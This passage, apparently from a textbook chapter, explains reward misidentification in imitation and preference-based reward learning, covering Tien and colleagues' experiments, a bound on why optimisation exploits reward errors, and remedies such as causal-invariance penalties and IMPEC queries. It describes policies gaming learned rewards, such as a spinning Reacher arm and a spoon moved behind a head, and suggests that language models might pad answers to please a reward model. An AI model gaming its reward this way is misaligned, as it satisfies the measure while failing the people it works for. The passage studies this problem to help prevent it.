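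Plain GAIL also failed on four other tasks, including stacking and insertion, where no extra blocks had been deliberately added. TRAIL reached the expert's level on these tasks. It also solved the lifting task when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations. The discriminator's use of colour may also help explain why GAIL's performance dropped more than cloning's after colour changes in the MAGICAL benchmark. But TRAIL can only remove differences that appear in the constraining sets. If the expert's recordings differ from the agent's in some irrelevant way only near the end of an episode, a constraining set made of early frames won't include that difference.

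### Rewards learned from comparisons

An engineer can also learn a reward by asking people which of two recorded runs they prefer. The usual model assumes that a person prefers run $B$ to run $A$ with probability

$$P(A\prec B)=\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}},$$

where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total rewards of the runs. Training adjusts the reward network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

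In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how well such rewards work when a policy optimises them. They used simulated tasks with a known true reward and labelled the run with the higher true reward in each pair as preferred, so the labels contained no human error. Each reward network trained on all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 runs, so the behaviour in the data was less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. The table gives percentages, and the success rates are averages over three training runs.

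| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move a two-jointed arm to a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding: bring food to a person's mouth | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch scratching: scratch a spot on a person's arm | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, in which the learned reward predicts preferences well on new runs from the same source but produces bad behaviour when a policy optimises it. On Reacher, the policy that optimised the learned reward folded up the arm and spun it very fast. The learned reward gave this policy 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward 3.4, so the failure came from the learned reward and not from the policy training.

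In the feeding task, the learned reward depended on the *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which is +10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 when it reaches the mouth and −20 when it is 20 cm behind it. In most of the runs the spoon approached from the front, where a smaller signed distance always means the spoon is closer. In those runs, a reward equal to minus the signed distance is just as accurate as one equal to minus the actual distance. But the signed-distance reward is 0 at the mouth and +20 at 20 cm past it, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

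The two failures need different remedies. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the motor commands, but the network also received the joint angles and speeds. Removing these distractor features improved performance drastically, and the policy did better as Tien and colleagues removed more of them. In the feeding task, removing irrelevant features didn't help, because the position of the spoon relative to the mouth is a true cause of the reward. The network used that position incorrectly, and masking inputs can't correct this.

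Hiding a true cause did even more damage. When the reward network for the feeding task had no information about the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded without that information in 99.0% of runs, so observing the food was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

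More comparisons do sometimes fix the problem. On HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward network trained on 780 comparisons gave more reward to the bad policy trained on it than to the good policy. The network trained on 52,326 comparisons gave more reward to the good policy, but the policy trained on that network still performed poorly, apparently because the policy training had failed.

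### Why optimisation finds the errors

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true return, $\hat J(\pi)$ its return under the learned reward, and $E(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)$ the error. Suppose $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the learned reward and $\pi^*$ the best for the true one. By definition $\hat J(\hat\pi)\ge\hat J(\pi^*)$, and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;E(\hat\pi)-E(\pi^*).$$

If the new policy is worse than the best one, the learned reward must overrate it by at least the difference. Test accuracy measures the reward's errors only on recorded runs, but policy training searches all the behaviour the robot is capable of and favours behaviour that the reward overrates. Training therefore in effect searches for the reward's errors, as the attacker in the previous section searches for a policy's errors, but without anyone intending it.

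Reacher's spinning shows how small the initial error can be. In the recorded runs, joint speed correlated slightly with reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose that weight is 0.01 and recorded speeds go up to 10. The error is then at most 0.1 per step, which rarely changes the outcome of a comparison. But an arm spinning at 1,000 gets 10 points per step, far more than it could earn by reaching the target.

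Scores on the training distribution can even rank rewards in the wrong order. Tien and colleagues trained two rewards for the feeding task, one on perfect labels and one on labels with random errors, and measured their distance from the true reward (0 means equivalent). The reward trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the runs used for reward learning (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it on the states that policies visited during training (0.164 against 0.130). An engineer who compared the two on recorded data would have picked the worse one, just as selecting by held-out error favored the worse Pong policy.

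Developers of language models also train reward models on pairwise comparisons, so the same mechanism could operate there. If raters preferred longer answers because those contained more useful facts, a reward model might learn to reward length itself, and a language model optimised against it would pad its answers. Tien and colleagues cite anecdotal reports of unintended behaviour from such training, but their own experiments are all on simulated control tasks, so their success rates are weak evidence of how large the effect is in language models.

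### Remedies for learned rewards

Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for going far from the recorded runs, where optimisation may cause failures, but performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. They had trained a network to distinguish states in the recorded runs from states the policy visited, and subtracted its estimate of the difference from the reward. They suspect that a better-designed penalty could still work.

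They also tried collecting new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten runs from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and updated the reward and the policy. This should expose a spinning arm as soon as one appears, but test error stayed low and the policies remained poor. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and they updated the existing networks only briefly in each round, so it is weak evidence against the approach in general.

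In the itch-scratching task, more data, a larger network and the removal of distractor features all failed to produce a robot that scratched. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one input showing whether the robot had just completed a scratch. The network already received the positions and forces needed to infer this, but hadn't learned to combine them. The fix requires someone to know which event matters and be able to detect it.

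**Causal invariance.** Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, apply to the discriminator the same idea that other researchers have applied to policies, which is to prefer features that mean the same thing in every setting. For data from setting $e$, the discriminator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}^e(D)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,\mathcal{L}^e(w\cdot D)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2.$$

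The penalty for a setting is large if rescaling the discriminator's output would reduce its loss there. This happens when the discriminator relies on a feature that identifies the expert reliably in one setting but not in another, so the penalty discourages the use of such features. The method needs data from different settings, such as demonstrations by several experts or runs from earlier stages of the policy's training.

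On the simulated Ant, the penalty raised GAIL's return from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, though results varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah it raised the return from 942 to 2,353, still far below the expert's 9,019. With a different training algorithm, an ordinary smoothness penalty did better than this one on HalfCheetah (4,118 against 2,788). The figures for a simple navigation task are mixed, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit. With two discriminator updates per round, GAIL did better without the penalty than with it at any of the four strengths tested. None of the experiments changed an irrelevant feature at test time, so they show that the penalty can improve imitation but not that the resulting reward ignores such features.

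**Active queries.** Another approach is to choose comparisons that distinguish between the candidate rewards. Chen and colleagues built six small grid-world tasks to test this. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms down when it stops. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, so a reward network may learn to reward standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal or the object to fetch has its usual position or colour in 90% of training layouts, and the remaining 10% contain the evidence that the reward doesn't depend on that position or colour.

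Their method, IMPEC, keeps the runs it has asked about in order of preference. It estimates how uncertain the reward network's weights are, and picks the next run $\xi$ whose rank $\psi$ in the list $T$ would reduce that uncertainty most:

$$I(\theta;\psi\mid T,\xi)=H(\theta\mid T,\xi)-H(\theta\mid\psi,T,\xi),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A person then makes a few comparisons to find the run's place in the list, and the method works out its relation to all the other runs from that. Sorting 100 runs in this way gives labels for all 4,950 pairs at the cost of several hundred questions.

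With the same number of questions, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 when the agent had to cross a row of lava, and from 3.5 to 7.2 in a version where the goal moved at test time. It made little difference when the agent had to fetch a key of an unfamiliar colour (10.6 to 11.5), and every method did badly at finding the right door. Each average covers only five training runs, and Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. Two older ways of choosing questions often did no better than choosing none. Most of the differences came from how many of the five runs ended with a reward for the wrong feature.

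IMPEC selects from existing runs. It can find the rare recording in which the water is calm and the agent is far from the goal. In the feeding task, it could use a query about a spoon behind the person's head only if a recorded run included that position.
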